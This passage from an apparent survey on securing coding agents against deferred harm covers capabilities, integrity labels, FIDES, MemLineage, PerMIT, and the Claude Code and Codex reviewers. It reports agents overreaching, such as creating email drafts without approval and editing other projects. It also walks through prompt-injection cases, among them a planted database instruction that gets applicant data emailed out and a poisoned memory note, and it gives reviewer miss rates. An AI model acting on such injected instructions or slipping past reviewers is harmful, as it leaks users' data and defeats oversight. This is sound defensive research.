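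Passing a capability with the request would not help here. At Tymshare, the compiler wrote to a file it should not have touched, whereas here the command interpreter opens the file the developer named and runs it as intended. This is the Trojan horse, which Hardy mentions as a "companion problem". On an ordinary system, a program runs with all the authority of the person who started it, no matter who wrote it.

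CaMeL and Progent could both help before the agent writes a file. A CaMeL policy could stop the agent from putting text from an untrusted source into a script. But a coding agent's edits normally depend on files it has read, so if the project came from a stranger, the policy would block almost every edit. Progent could forbid changes to the test script, unless changing it was the task. Once either system allows the write, the script on disk looks like any other file. CaMeL's tags stay in its interpreter, where the developer's terminal can't check them.

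*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a similar limit for a system of narrowed capabilities for agents that pass work to one another. These capabilities can stop an agent from sending data to a destination it has no right to use. But if a destination is both permitted and visible to outsiders, no check that ignores what the agent sends, and how much, can prevent a leak. The proof is about leaks, but writing a script seems to raise the same difficulty. If the agent may write the file and another program will run it, only the contents distinguish a good edit from a bad one.

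Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem by connecting three agents, each running CaMeL. The first coordinated the work, the second searched a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction, which neither of the first two agents obeyed, because each treated the database text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

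Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the first part. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 percentage points.

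This works because the researchers controlled both the agent that wrote the message and the agent that received it. But a shell script has no separate part for untrusted data. A command interpreter runs all of it, and a harness can't change that by controlling only how the script is written.

### Giving the reader less authority

Capability designers sensibly propose limiting the authority of the program that reads the file as well. If the developer's terminal gave a test runner access only to the project's files and a place to save results, the harmful line could not reach anything else.

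The table applies this to four common readers. It assumes that each gets only what its job requires.

| Reader | Authority it needs | What a harmful edit could still do |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Code formatter | Read and write source files | Damage the source code |
| Test runner | Read the project, write results | Report that broken code works |
| Package manager | Reach approved download sites, write the project's libraries | Install a harmful library |
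| Build server | Read the source, write the release | Put harmful code in the release |

On a typical Linux or Mac computer, a program receives file names as text and opens the files with the user's full authority. Existing development tools, such as compilers and package managers, also look for settings in the home folder, search lists of locations, and start other programs by name. All of these requests would fail in Capsicum's capability mode. Its designers ran into this problem with tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic. Once in capability mode, tcpdump could no longer look up the names of other computers, because the standard code for doing so opened files and network connections itself.

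A full conversion would therefore require changes at several levels:

- The terminal would have to open the files a command needs and pass descriptors, as the launcher does in the Texas example.
- Tools would have to request their settings and libraries from whatever started them.
- Build scripts would have to state what access each program they start should receive.

The last change is awkward because an agent that can edit the build script could also edit that statement. Someone else would have to set a limit that the script could narrow but not widen. The limit would also need updating when a new library needed network access, and a developer in a hurry might allow everything.

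Hardy argued that capabilities had to be the foundation of the whole system, since some systems that added them to older mechanisms "suffered more from the combined disadvantages" than they gained. A software team cannot realistically replace the foundations of Linux or macOS. Capsicum is evidence that a partial approach can still be useful, since one program can adopt it without the others, but each program's developers have to choose to adopt it.

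For most teams, running tests and builds in a container or virtual machine is still the better choice because they don't have to rewrite any tools. It is less precise because everything inside shares the same access, so a formatter can reach the network if the package manager can. Running jobs that need passwords in separate containers reduces this problem.

Capability-based security works best for formatters, test runners and other tools that run often and need little access. It works least well for the build server, which must be able to write the release even if its other access is narrow.

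## Labels that record who wrote a file

A build server has to write the release, so limiting its access can't prevent it from putting harmful code there. But if it had a record of where each script came from, it could refuse to run one that a stranger had influenced. Integrity labels provide this record by marking data according to how much its source is trusted, and rules then limit what low-trust data can affect. CaMeL tags values in a similar way while a program runs, but deferred execution needs labels that stay with a file until something reads it, perhaps weeks later.

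### Biba's rules

Kenneth Biba of MITRE set out the standard rules in 1977, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Military systems already used ranked levels to keep secrets from leaking, and Biba used them to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Every subject s has an integrity level I(s), and every object o has an integrity level I(o). A higher number means more trust.

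- **Reading:** s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s), so a program can't take in anything less trusted than itself.
- **Writing:** s may write o only if I(s) ≥ I(o), so a program can't change anything more trusted than itself.

If a program reads one file and writes another, the rules together require I(first file) ≥ I(program) ≥ I(second file). Data can therefore move only to the same integrity level or a lower one, however many programs pass it along. The access matrix showed only who could write the build script, while Biba's rules also limit what can reach the release through the server, whatever the server does with the script.

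The rules are too strict for most agents. Suppose web pages have level 0 and a project's build script has level 1. An agent at level 1 can edit the script but can't read the web, while an agent at level 0 can read both but can't edit the script. A developer usually wants one agent to read the web and edit the script.

Biba also described a looser variant, the low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level when it reads something at a lower level. After s reads o, I(s) becomes the smaller of I(s) and I(o). An agent could start at level 1, edit the build script, and then read a web page at level 0. It would then drop to level 0 and could no longer edit the script.

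### Clark and Wilson's alternative

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, that businesses protect data differently. A bank doesn't mainly rank its clerks by trustworthiness. It lets account balances change only through procedures such as deposits and transfers, which keep the books consistent. Their model has four main requirements:

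- Trusted data changes only through approved procedures.
- The system records which users may run which procedures on which data.
- Someone certifies that each procedure keeps the data valid, and that person may not also run it.
- A procedure that accepts untrusted input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

The last requirement provides a legitimate route from low trust to high trust, which Biba's strict rules don't have. The build server that accepts only a version number works this way. Many software teams do something similar with their main branch, merging a change only after a colleague has reviewed it and the tests have passed. The team then has to trust the procedure and whoever approved the change, but not every contributor.

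### One note in two sessions

Suppose a developer asks an agent how to set up a testing library. The agent reads a web page with a malicious sentence saying that projects should email their test reports to a certain address, and saves this advice as a project note. A week later, the developer asks a new session to run the tests and share the results. The table applies the low-water-mark policy to this example.

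| Step | If the store keeps the label | If the store drops the label |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The developer makes the request | Agent: high | Agent: high |
| The agent reads the web page | Agent: low | Agent: low |
| The agent saves the note | Note: low | Note: none |
| A new session starts | Agent: high | Agent: high |
| The agent loads the note | Agent: low | Agent: high |
| The agent tries to email the report | The harness blocks it or asks | The harness allows it |

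Without the label, the note looks like any other text the agent wrote for the project, so the harness treats it as trustworthy. The web page's advice gains a higher trust level only because the agent saved it and loaded it again. The harness applied its policy correctly in both sessions, but in the second it had no record that the advice came from a web page.

Ordinary storage can easily lose labels. A file system can attach extra attributes to a file, but Git saves little besides the file's contents and whether it is executable. A label stored as an attribute would therefore not reach a colleague who downloads the project. Memory stores can also lose labels if they save only the text of a note. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) similarly argues that without mandatory labels, secret information leaks between sessions by default. One remedy is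 to save the labels separately. NeuroTaint, the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), saves its record of influences and restores it in a later session.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES applies labels to everything in an agent's context, and hides untrusted text from the planning model so that the context can stay trusted for longer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label:

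- **Integrity** is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything based on both is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U.
- **Confidentiality** lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

The harness can't determine which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. It checks each tool call against a policy before running it. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, must be based on trusted data, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents. Calls to some tools must pass both checks, while calls to others must pass just one.

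If the planning model read every email and web page directly, its context would soon be untrusted and it could do very little. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in variables. For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails. The harness stores the untrusted text in variables and gives the planning model only their names, so its context stays trusted.
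2. The planning model asks a quarantined model, like CaMeL's, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer. A hostile email could have changed it, but could not have added any instructions.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

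The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, because it came from the emails. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. The planning model can also open a variable and read all of it, which makes its context untrusted. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, it can then change its plan after reading something, but it loses access to some tools.

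Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either, so the labels and policies were enough to stop the attacks. Hiding text let the agent finish more of its ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there was no attack.

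| Setup | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

On average, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks. Some of its failures were intended, because several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

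The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas developers of a real product have to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from. They also left out attacks that only changed what the agent told the user, such as making it praise a particular destination. The version they tested did not restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers, so the results don't show how well that restriction works.

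The policy for creating a file checked whether the decision to create it came from trusted data, but did not check the label on the contents. An agent could therefore write untrusted text into a file as long as the decision to do so was trusted. FIDES's formal model gives stored data the label of everything that influenced it. In the tests, however, the software around each tool assigned labels whenever the tool read something, so a saved note would get whatever label that software gave to notes in general.

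### Labels that stay with a memory entry

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores the label with each memory entry, along with who wrote the entry and which earlier entries, its parents, were in the model's context at the time. The writer adds a cryptographic signature, so any change to the label made without the writer's key can be detected.

Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so here a higher number means less trust. A new entry c gets its label from its parents:

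trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, estimates how much parent p influenced the new entry. Parents whose weight is at or below the threshold τ don't count. When a later session retrieves an entry, the harness verifies its signature. Before a sensitive action, the harness checks the labels of the entries the action relies on.

One test of MemLineage closely resembles the note example. In one session, an agent summarised an outside company's document and saved the summary. In the next, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. With no protection, the store treated the summary as trusted and the email went out. Signatures alone didn't stop the email, because the agent really had written the summary. With MemLineage, the summary kept its external label and the harness blocked the email. Withholding all memories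 from the second session also prevented the email, but then the agent couldn't use the summary.

The agent in that test followed a script, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often a real model would need it. Ouyang and Hou also ran the test with live models. Without protection, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the email in 25% of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. Signing and checking took less than a millisecond per operation.

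The main tests gave every retrieved parent full weight. Estimating the weights would produce fewer untrusted labels but could miss a real influence. In one scripted series, each entry summarised the one before, and the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, reaching about 0.22 by the fifth summary. With a threshold of 0.3, none of that summary's parents counted, so MemLineage labelled it trusted even though the series began with an external document. Ouyang and Hou concluded that a series this long needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. An attacker could also get untrusted content labelled trusted by tricking the model that estimates the weights into giving low scores.

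### When everything becomes untrusted

The high-water mark, a 1969 rule for protecting secrets, had a similar problem. It raised a file's secrecy level to match the most secret work a user had open. If someone writing a secret report looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became secret. Over time, everything moved towards the highest level.

Integrity labels tend to move down in the same way. A coding agent reads documentation, error messages, bug reports and code from outside contributors. Once any of this is in its context, strict rules label its next edit as untrusted. Any session that later reads the edited file becomes untrusted too. Before long, most of the project would have the lowest label, and a harness that stopped untrusted data from influencing commands would not let the agent run the tests. This would happen quickly in the four open-source agents that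 Pirch and colleagues studied, because they all put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, tested how well an agent could do ordinary tasks under a strict policy that stopped it from sending anything once it had read outside material or retrieved a memory based on such material. They combined the scores from seven groups of tasks using a harmonic mean, which is zero if the agent fails any one group completely. The strict policy scored zero with every model and memory system they tried.

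A few attacks still succeeded because the email search tool did not update the label that the tool for sending emails checked. The policy would have blocked these emails if the label had been updated. Labels work only if every tool that brings in outside data updates them correctly.

Labeling smaller units would reduce the problem. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item separately, so one hostile page doesn't affect every note. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can get lost when models combine and paraphrase what they read. It also warns that treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work. Some researchers try to find which messages influenced an answer and then regenerate it from those alone. This can justify a less restrictive label, but only if the model identifies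 the influences correctly.

### Who may raise a label?

The usual answer is endorsement, a controlled decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted. It gives low-trust data an approved way to reach a higher trust level, much as Clark and Wilson's procedures do. The system then has to trust whoever makes the decision.

A narrow checker is the easiest to trust, because a developer can read its code to see what it accepts. But if it only confirms that a version number has the right form, an attacker could still choose an old version with a known flaw, so a careful checker would also limit which versions are acceptable. A signature is another kind of evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that code changes from an authenticated maintainer might justify a less restrictive label. The user must then trust the maintainer's judgement and the security of their account.

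A person can also raise a label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, added this option to FIDES in a system called PRUDENTIA. In their example, an email lists ten jobs, each of which requires a consequential action. The person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 human decisions across AgentDojo, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73% against 76%). With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without human help, compared with 24% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. No people took part in the tests. The researchers counted the decisions a user would have had to make, and assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks.

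This assumption matters more for an endorsement than for an ordinary approval. Someone who endorses the email endorses everything in it, including any hostile instruction they didn't notice. Ten separate approvals would give them more chances to spot it, although they might pay less attention to each one. Endorsement seems best for short texts that a person can read in full.

PerMIT requires endorsement of smaller items, namely individual values. A quarantined model searches the agent's memory, and the main model receives only references to untrusted values. Before such a value can reach a sensitive tool, a person or another model has to accept it at a gate that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original request. Jiang and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to show that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or accepted in exactly that form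 for that tool.

The proof relies on correct labels for each source, stored text that can't change, and a gate that displays values faithfully. A user's acceptance has no time limit and isn't tied to a task, so if the user accepts an address for one email, the agent may use it for later emails with different contents.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on attacks in which a hostile email plants a memory that a later session may act on. When each of the four main models checked its own requests at the gate, no attacks succeeded. Combined scores on ordinary tasks ranged from 79 to 90 out of 100, compared with zero for the strict policy. The models rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests, and two much smaller checking models rejected 8% to 32%.

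These results are weaker evidence about the checkers than they seem. Even with a gate that accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, and none did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so most attacks must have failed for reasons other than the checkers. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attacks designed to fool the checking models.

PerMIT can also share endorsements between users. Once enough people have accepted an entry for a particular tool, others can use it with that tool without checking it themselves. In a simulation with 120 users, this reduced required approvals by 38%. The researchers calculated that a harmful entry would get through in less than 0.9% of attempts if each honest reviewer had at least a 60% chance of catching it. That detection rate seems optimistic for people. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Checking harmless-looking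 text is a different task, but at that rate the formula's upper limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The risk also rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they all relied on the same model.

Users often have little say in what starts out as trusted. Michael and Roesner found that systems with security labels often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. The product's maker then decides whether, for example, a colleague's email counts as trusted.

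Source code changes too often for a person to endorse every version, but a harness could use the label to decide where code runs. Code with a low label would run only in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords. The team would raise the code's label when a reviewer merged the change into the main branch, and the build server would publish only from that branch. The label would have to be stored where the agent couldn't change it, and every program allowed to run the code outside that environment would have to check the label.

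## What an oversight scheme needs to know about an action

A build server can use an integrity label to check who influenced a script, but not to determine what the script will do or which passwords it will be able to use. A harness deciding whether to allow the original edit would need that information too. It usually has much less, such as a tool's name, a command's text or a second model's risk assessment.

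### Who supplies the classification

The simplest schemes sort actions by tool name. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) lists 15 permissions for office agents, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, and assigns each to one of three risk tiers. Agents get the lowest-risk permissions by default, need a justification for the middle tier, and don't normally get the riskiest. The scheme separates reading from writing wherever the risks differ, since reading mainly risks a leak, while writing can have lasting effects or let the agent impersonate an employee. It also forbids some combinations of permissions, so an agent that can read the company's database can't email outsiders during the same task.

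A tool's name is reliable, because the harness must identify the tool before calling it. But the name of a general-purpose tool gives little information about what a particular call will do. A shell tool can do almost anything the user's account can do, and an edit tool changes a build script the same way it changes a help page.

Users and companies supply command patterns, which allow or block any command that starts a certain way. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow patterns, such as one covering only a project's test command, and warns that broad ones often remove the boundary they are meant to guard. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 43% had a rule allowing any command that starts with an interpreter, such as Python. A rule that broad in effect approves any program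 the agent can write.

Even a narrow pattern can't show what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes old build output and rebuilds the software. In one project it deletes only the build folder, but in another with a different build file it deletes the source code and the Git history.

A third kind of classification comes from the authors of tool servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting these servers to agents, lets a server attach four hints to each tool:

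- **Read-only:** the tool doesn't change anything.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things instead of only adding to them.
- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside systems, such as the web.

A careless or dishonest author can mark a deletion tool as read-only, so the protocol's specification warns against relying on hints from untrusted servers. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool marked destructive, even if the server also marks the tool as read-only. This rule handles contradictory hints safely but can't detect false ones. The hints also describe the tool in general, so a tool that writes files has the same hints whichever file it changes.

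A reviewer model can consider a particular action alongside the user's request. It usually has to work out from the text what a command will do, and it can get this wrong. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called CAPER to give the reviewer better evidence:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there, with the network off.
2. It records file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of password files, and condenses them into a report of a few kilobytes.
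3. A reviewer model compares the report with what the user asked for.
4. If the reviewer approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command could delete or overwrite a file it shouldn't. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Every dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and CAPER blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block both or neither. On SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks, the rate of harm was 6.7% with CAPER and at least 14.8% with the others. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers replaced Anthropic's models with other companies', so the results don't show how the product performs in normal use.

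### What Claude Code sends for review

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods. According to Anthropic, each action goes through the following steps, and the first that applies decides what happens:

1. **Permission rules.** If a deny, ask or allow rule matches, the harness follows it. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command. An allow rule also can't approve a write to a protected path, which goes to the reviewer instead.
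2. **Reads and ordinary edits.** These go ahead if they are inside the working folder.
3. **Everything else.** The reviewer decides on most other actions, including shell commands that can change something and web requests. A few have their own rules, such as deleting the user's home folder.

If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

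Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits skip the reviewer because the user can check them through version control and because reviewing each one would slow down routine work. The reviewer has two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

The harness withholds tool results and the agent's own explanations from the reviewer. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something dangerous. But without the tool results, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail of an action came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

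Anthropic, the user's company and the user can all write rules for the reviewer in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how the reviewer ranks them. Some blocks are absolute, including a built-in one on sending private data to outsiders. An exception in the rules or a specific request from the user can override the others. For example, the user can authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, by asking to force-push this branch, but not by asking to "clean up the repo". The reviewer ignores rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project or a build step could add its own exceptions there.

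### A change judged by what it will do later

Since ordinary edits skip the reviewer, a harmful line can be in a build script before any model has checked it. Claude Code has two rules that partly make up for this. Under one of them, if the agent writes a file and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the file's contents as well as the command that runs it. It has those contents because the tool calls it receives include the earlier edit.

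The other rule, which blocks some commits and pushes because of what the change will do when it runs, covers files that another program will run. Anthropic's examples include:

- a build server's workflow that passes a password to a destination that doesn't already receive it
- a script that reads stored passwords and sends them elsewhere
- a setting that makes a release publish more than before.

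A request to "commit the new workflow" doesn't clear the block, because it doesn't mention the password transfer.

A commit is normally one of the safest things an agent can do, because it only saves a version of the project. Here, though, a different program, perhaps on another machine, will act on the change later with its own passwords. The reviewer therefore has to consider part of the authority the agent would gain through the build server, as well as the agent's permission to commit. Checking at the commit is also practical, because the agent has usually finished its edits by then and one check can cover them together.

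### What Codex sends for review

Codex's optional Auto-review applies only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox or to do something else that already needs approval. The cases OpenAI lists are commands that need extra access, blocked network requests, edits outside the writable folders, some tool-server calls, and visits to new websites in the browser. Commands and edits inside the sandbox go ahead without review.

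OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this leaves out. It describes 10,000 actions by agents inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer considered the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

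Codex's reviewer judges how risky an action is and whether the user authorised it. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them, and high-risk actions only if there is enough authorisation. It refuses critical-risk actions. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it receives relevant tool outputs and can look at files itself, so it may be able to tell where an instruction came from. However, hostile text in those outputs could mislead it.

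After a denial, the harness tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. Codex also keeps transcripts of these reviews by default, so the user can see why the reviewer allowed or refused an action. OpenAI described this version in May 2026 and has since updated the reviewer.

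### How often reviewer models miss dangerous actions

The table gives the error rates the two companies have published. Each test used different actions, so readers can't use the rates to rank the products or to tell clearly whether they have improved.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
| :-- | :-- | --: |
| Claude Code, when auto mode was new | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
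| Claude Code, when auto mode was new | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections meant to steal data or run hostile code | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to human testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |

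Claude Code's 17% figure comes from actions that agents actually tried to take, so it is more relevant to ordinary use than most of the other figures. But it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push.

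False alarms also matter, because too many would bring back the interruptions. On 10,000 real tool calls, Claude Code's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

The 0.7% figure for Codex leaves out prompt injections that try to delete or tamper with data. With those included, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. Claude Code's reviewer missed 12% of Apollo's unusually difficult attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a Git repository was public. Anthropic says the 7% shouldn't be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use.

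Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and a model graded the sessions.

These rates apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode let through 81% of the risky actions. Many of those actions never reached the reviewer because the agent made them as ordinary file edits. The 81% figure is secondhand and comes from unusually unclear requests, so it is weak evidence about everyday use. The missed edits are more relevant to deferred execution, because even a perfect reviewer can't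 block an action that the harness doesn't send it.

### How people answer permission requests

Vendors introduced reviewer models largely because users approve so many prompts. Michael and Roesner looked at whether researchers had proposed better ways for users to set permissions themselves. They collected 30 papers and projects by following citations and kept the 21 that described a working method for individual users. They classified each by how users state their wishes, how the system turns these into rules, and how it enforces those rules.

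Twelve of the 21 systems reduced the work for users, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven used a formal notation for their policies. Twelve enforced their policies with fixed rules or by asking the user, without relying on a model's judgement. No system did all three, and only six clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later.

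Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. They tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave decisions to a model that users had little control over. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting was "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed approval for such actions. The researchers couldn't inspect the products' code, and the products may have changed since.

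In a practitioner study that appeared in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked users how they decide. They based their survey on the 18 interviews, and 107 of the 115 respondents answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of their answers.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
| :-- | --: |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
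| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They are more willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| They are more willing to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| They are less willing if the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and some probably overstated their care. They rated reading as safer than writing, as is usual, but they also considered whether an action fitted the task, which a permission to write files doesn't capture. Several interviewees had seen an agent stay within its permissions but do more than they wanted, such as changing other projects in the same workspace.

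Approval fatigue came up often in the interviews. One person said that repeated similar requests had made them stop caring. Another, with three hours to finish a task, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned only to test the result. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

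Some researchers use past approvals to reduce the number of requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in various situations, then predicted their other answers with 85.1% accuracy. But the participants often allowed too much or too little, so accurate predictions could repeat their mistakes. *Hedwig* (2026), a system by Shukla and colleagues, took a simulated user's 95% approval rate as a sign that the user wanted fewer check-ins, though a high rate may reflect fatigue instead of trust. The system relaxed only the check on low-risk plans and kept others, such as those for security-sensitive files.

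Letting users write rules about consequences may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. User-written rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or using a reviewer model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still got prompts, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

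### What each scheme takes into account

The next table compares the main schemes on six facts that matter for deferred execution. "Partly" means a scheme covers the fact only in some cases or leaves a model to infer it.

| Scheme | Later readers | Readers' authority | Time of effect | Source of content | Changes to the agent's own rules | Reversibility |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
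| Tool names and command patterns | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| MCP hints | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Protected paths | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Code's reviewer | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Codex's reviewer | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| CAPER | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Integrity labels | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
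| YoloFS | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the schemes consider in some form whether an action can be undone. An MCP server can mark a tool as destructive, and both reviewers try to stop damage that the user can't undo. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work in the project before a command that might discard it, and reports the result to its reviewer. Practitioners also care about this, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt show whether and how the user can undo the action.

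The columns for readers and their authority are nearly empty. A list of protected paths reflects a vendor's knowledge of which programs act on certain files, but the harness doesn't store what those programs can access. Claude Code's reviewer considers a build server's passwords only in cases the commit rule covers. CAPER's reviewer has instructions to consider behaviour that a command sets up for a later installation, build, commit or startup, but it receives no list of the programs that might be involved, so it has to guess.

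### Three harmless writes

Suppose an agent makes three harmless changes. It adds a comment to the source code, adds a line to a test script that prints the date, and saves a memory note that the user prefers short answers. The agent has read only the user's request and the team's own code.

| Scheme | Comment | Test script | Memory note |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Tool names | An edit | An edit | An edit, or a call to a memory tool |
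| Command patterns | No match if the agent uses its edit tool | No match if the agent uses its edit tool | No match if the agent uses its edit tool |
| MCP hints | A change that may be destructive | A change that may be destructive | Possibly a safe addition |
| Protected paths | Unprotected | Unprotected | Exempt in Claude Code |
| Claude Code's reviewer | Skipped until the commit | Skipped until the commit | Skipped |
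| Codex's reviewer | Skipped inside the sandbox | Skipped inside the sandbox | Skipped, since a background process writes the notes |
| CAPER | The reviewer reads the new text | The reviewer reads the new text | The reviewer reads the note if a command saves it in the project |
| Integrity labels | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| YoloFS | Held until the user accepts it | Held until the user accepts it | Held, if YoloFS covers the notes folder |

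No scheme has a separate category for the test script, although it is the only one of the three that a command interpreter will run. CAPER can report only that the file changed, because running the agent's edit doesn't run the tests. Its reviewer could notice that this file is different by reading the new text, but would still have to predict the later effect, much as a reviewer working from text alone would.

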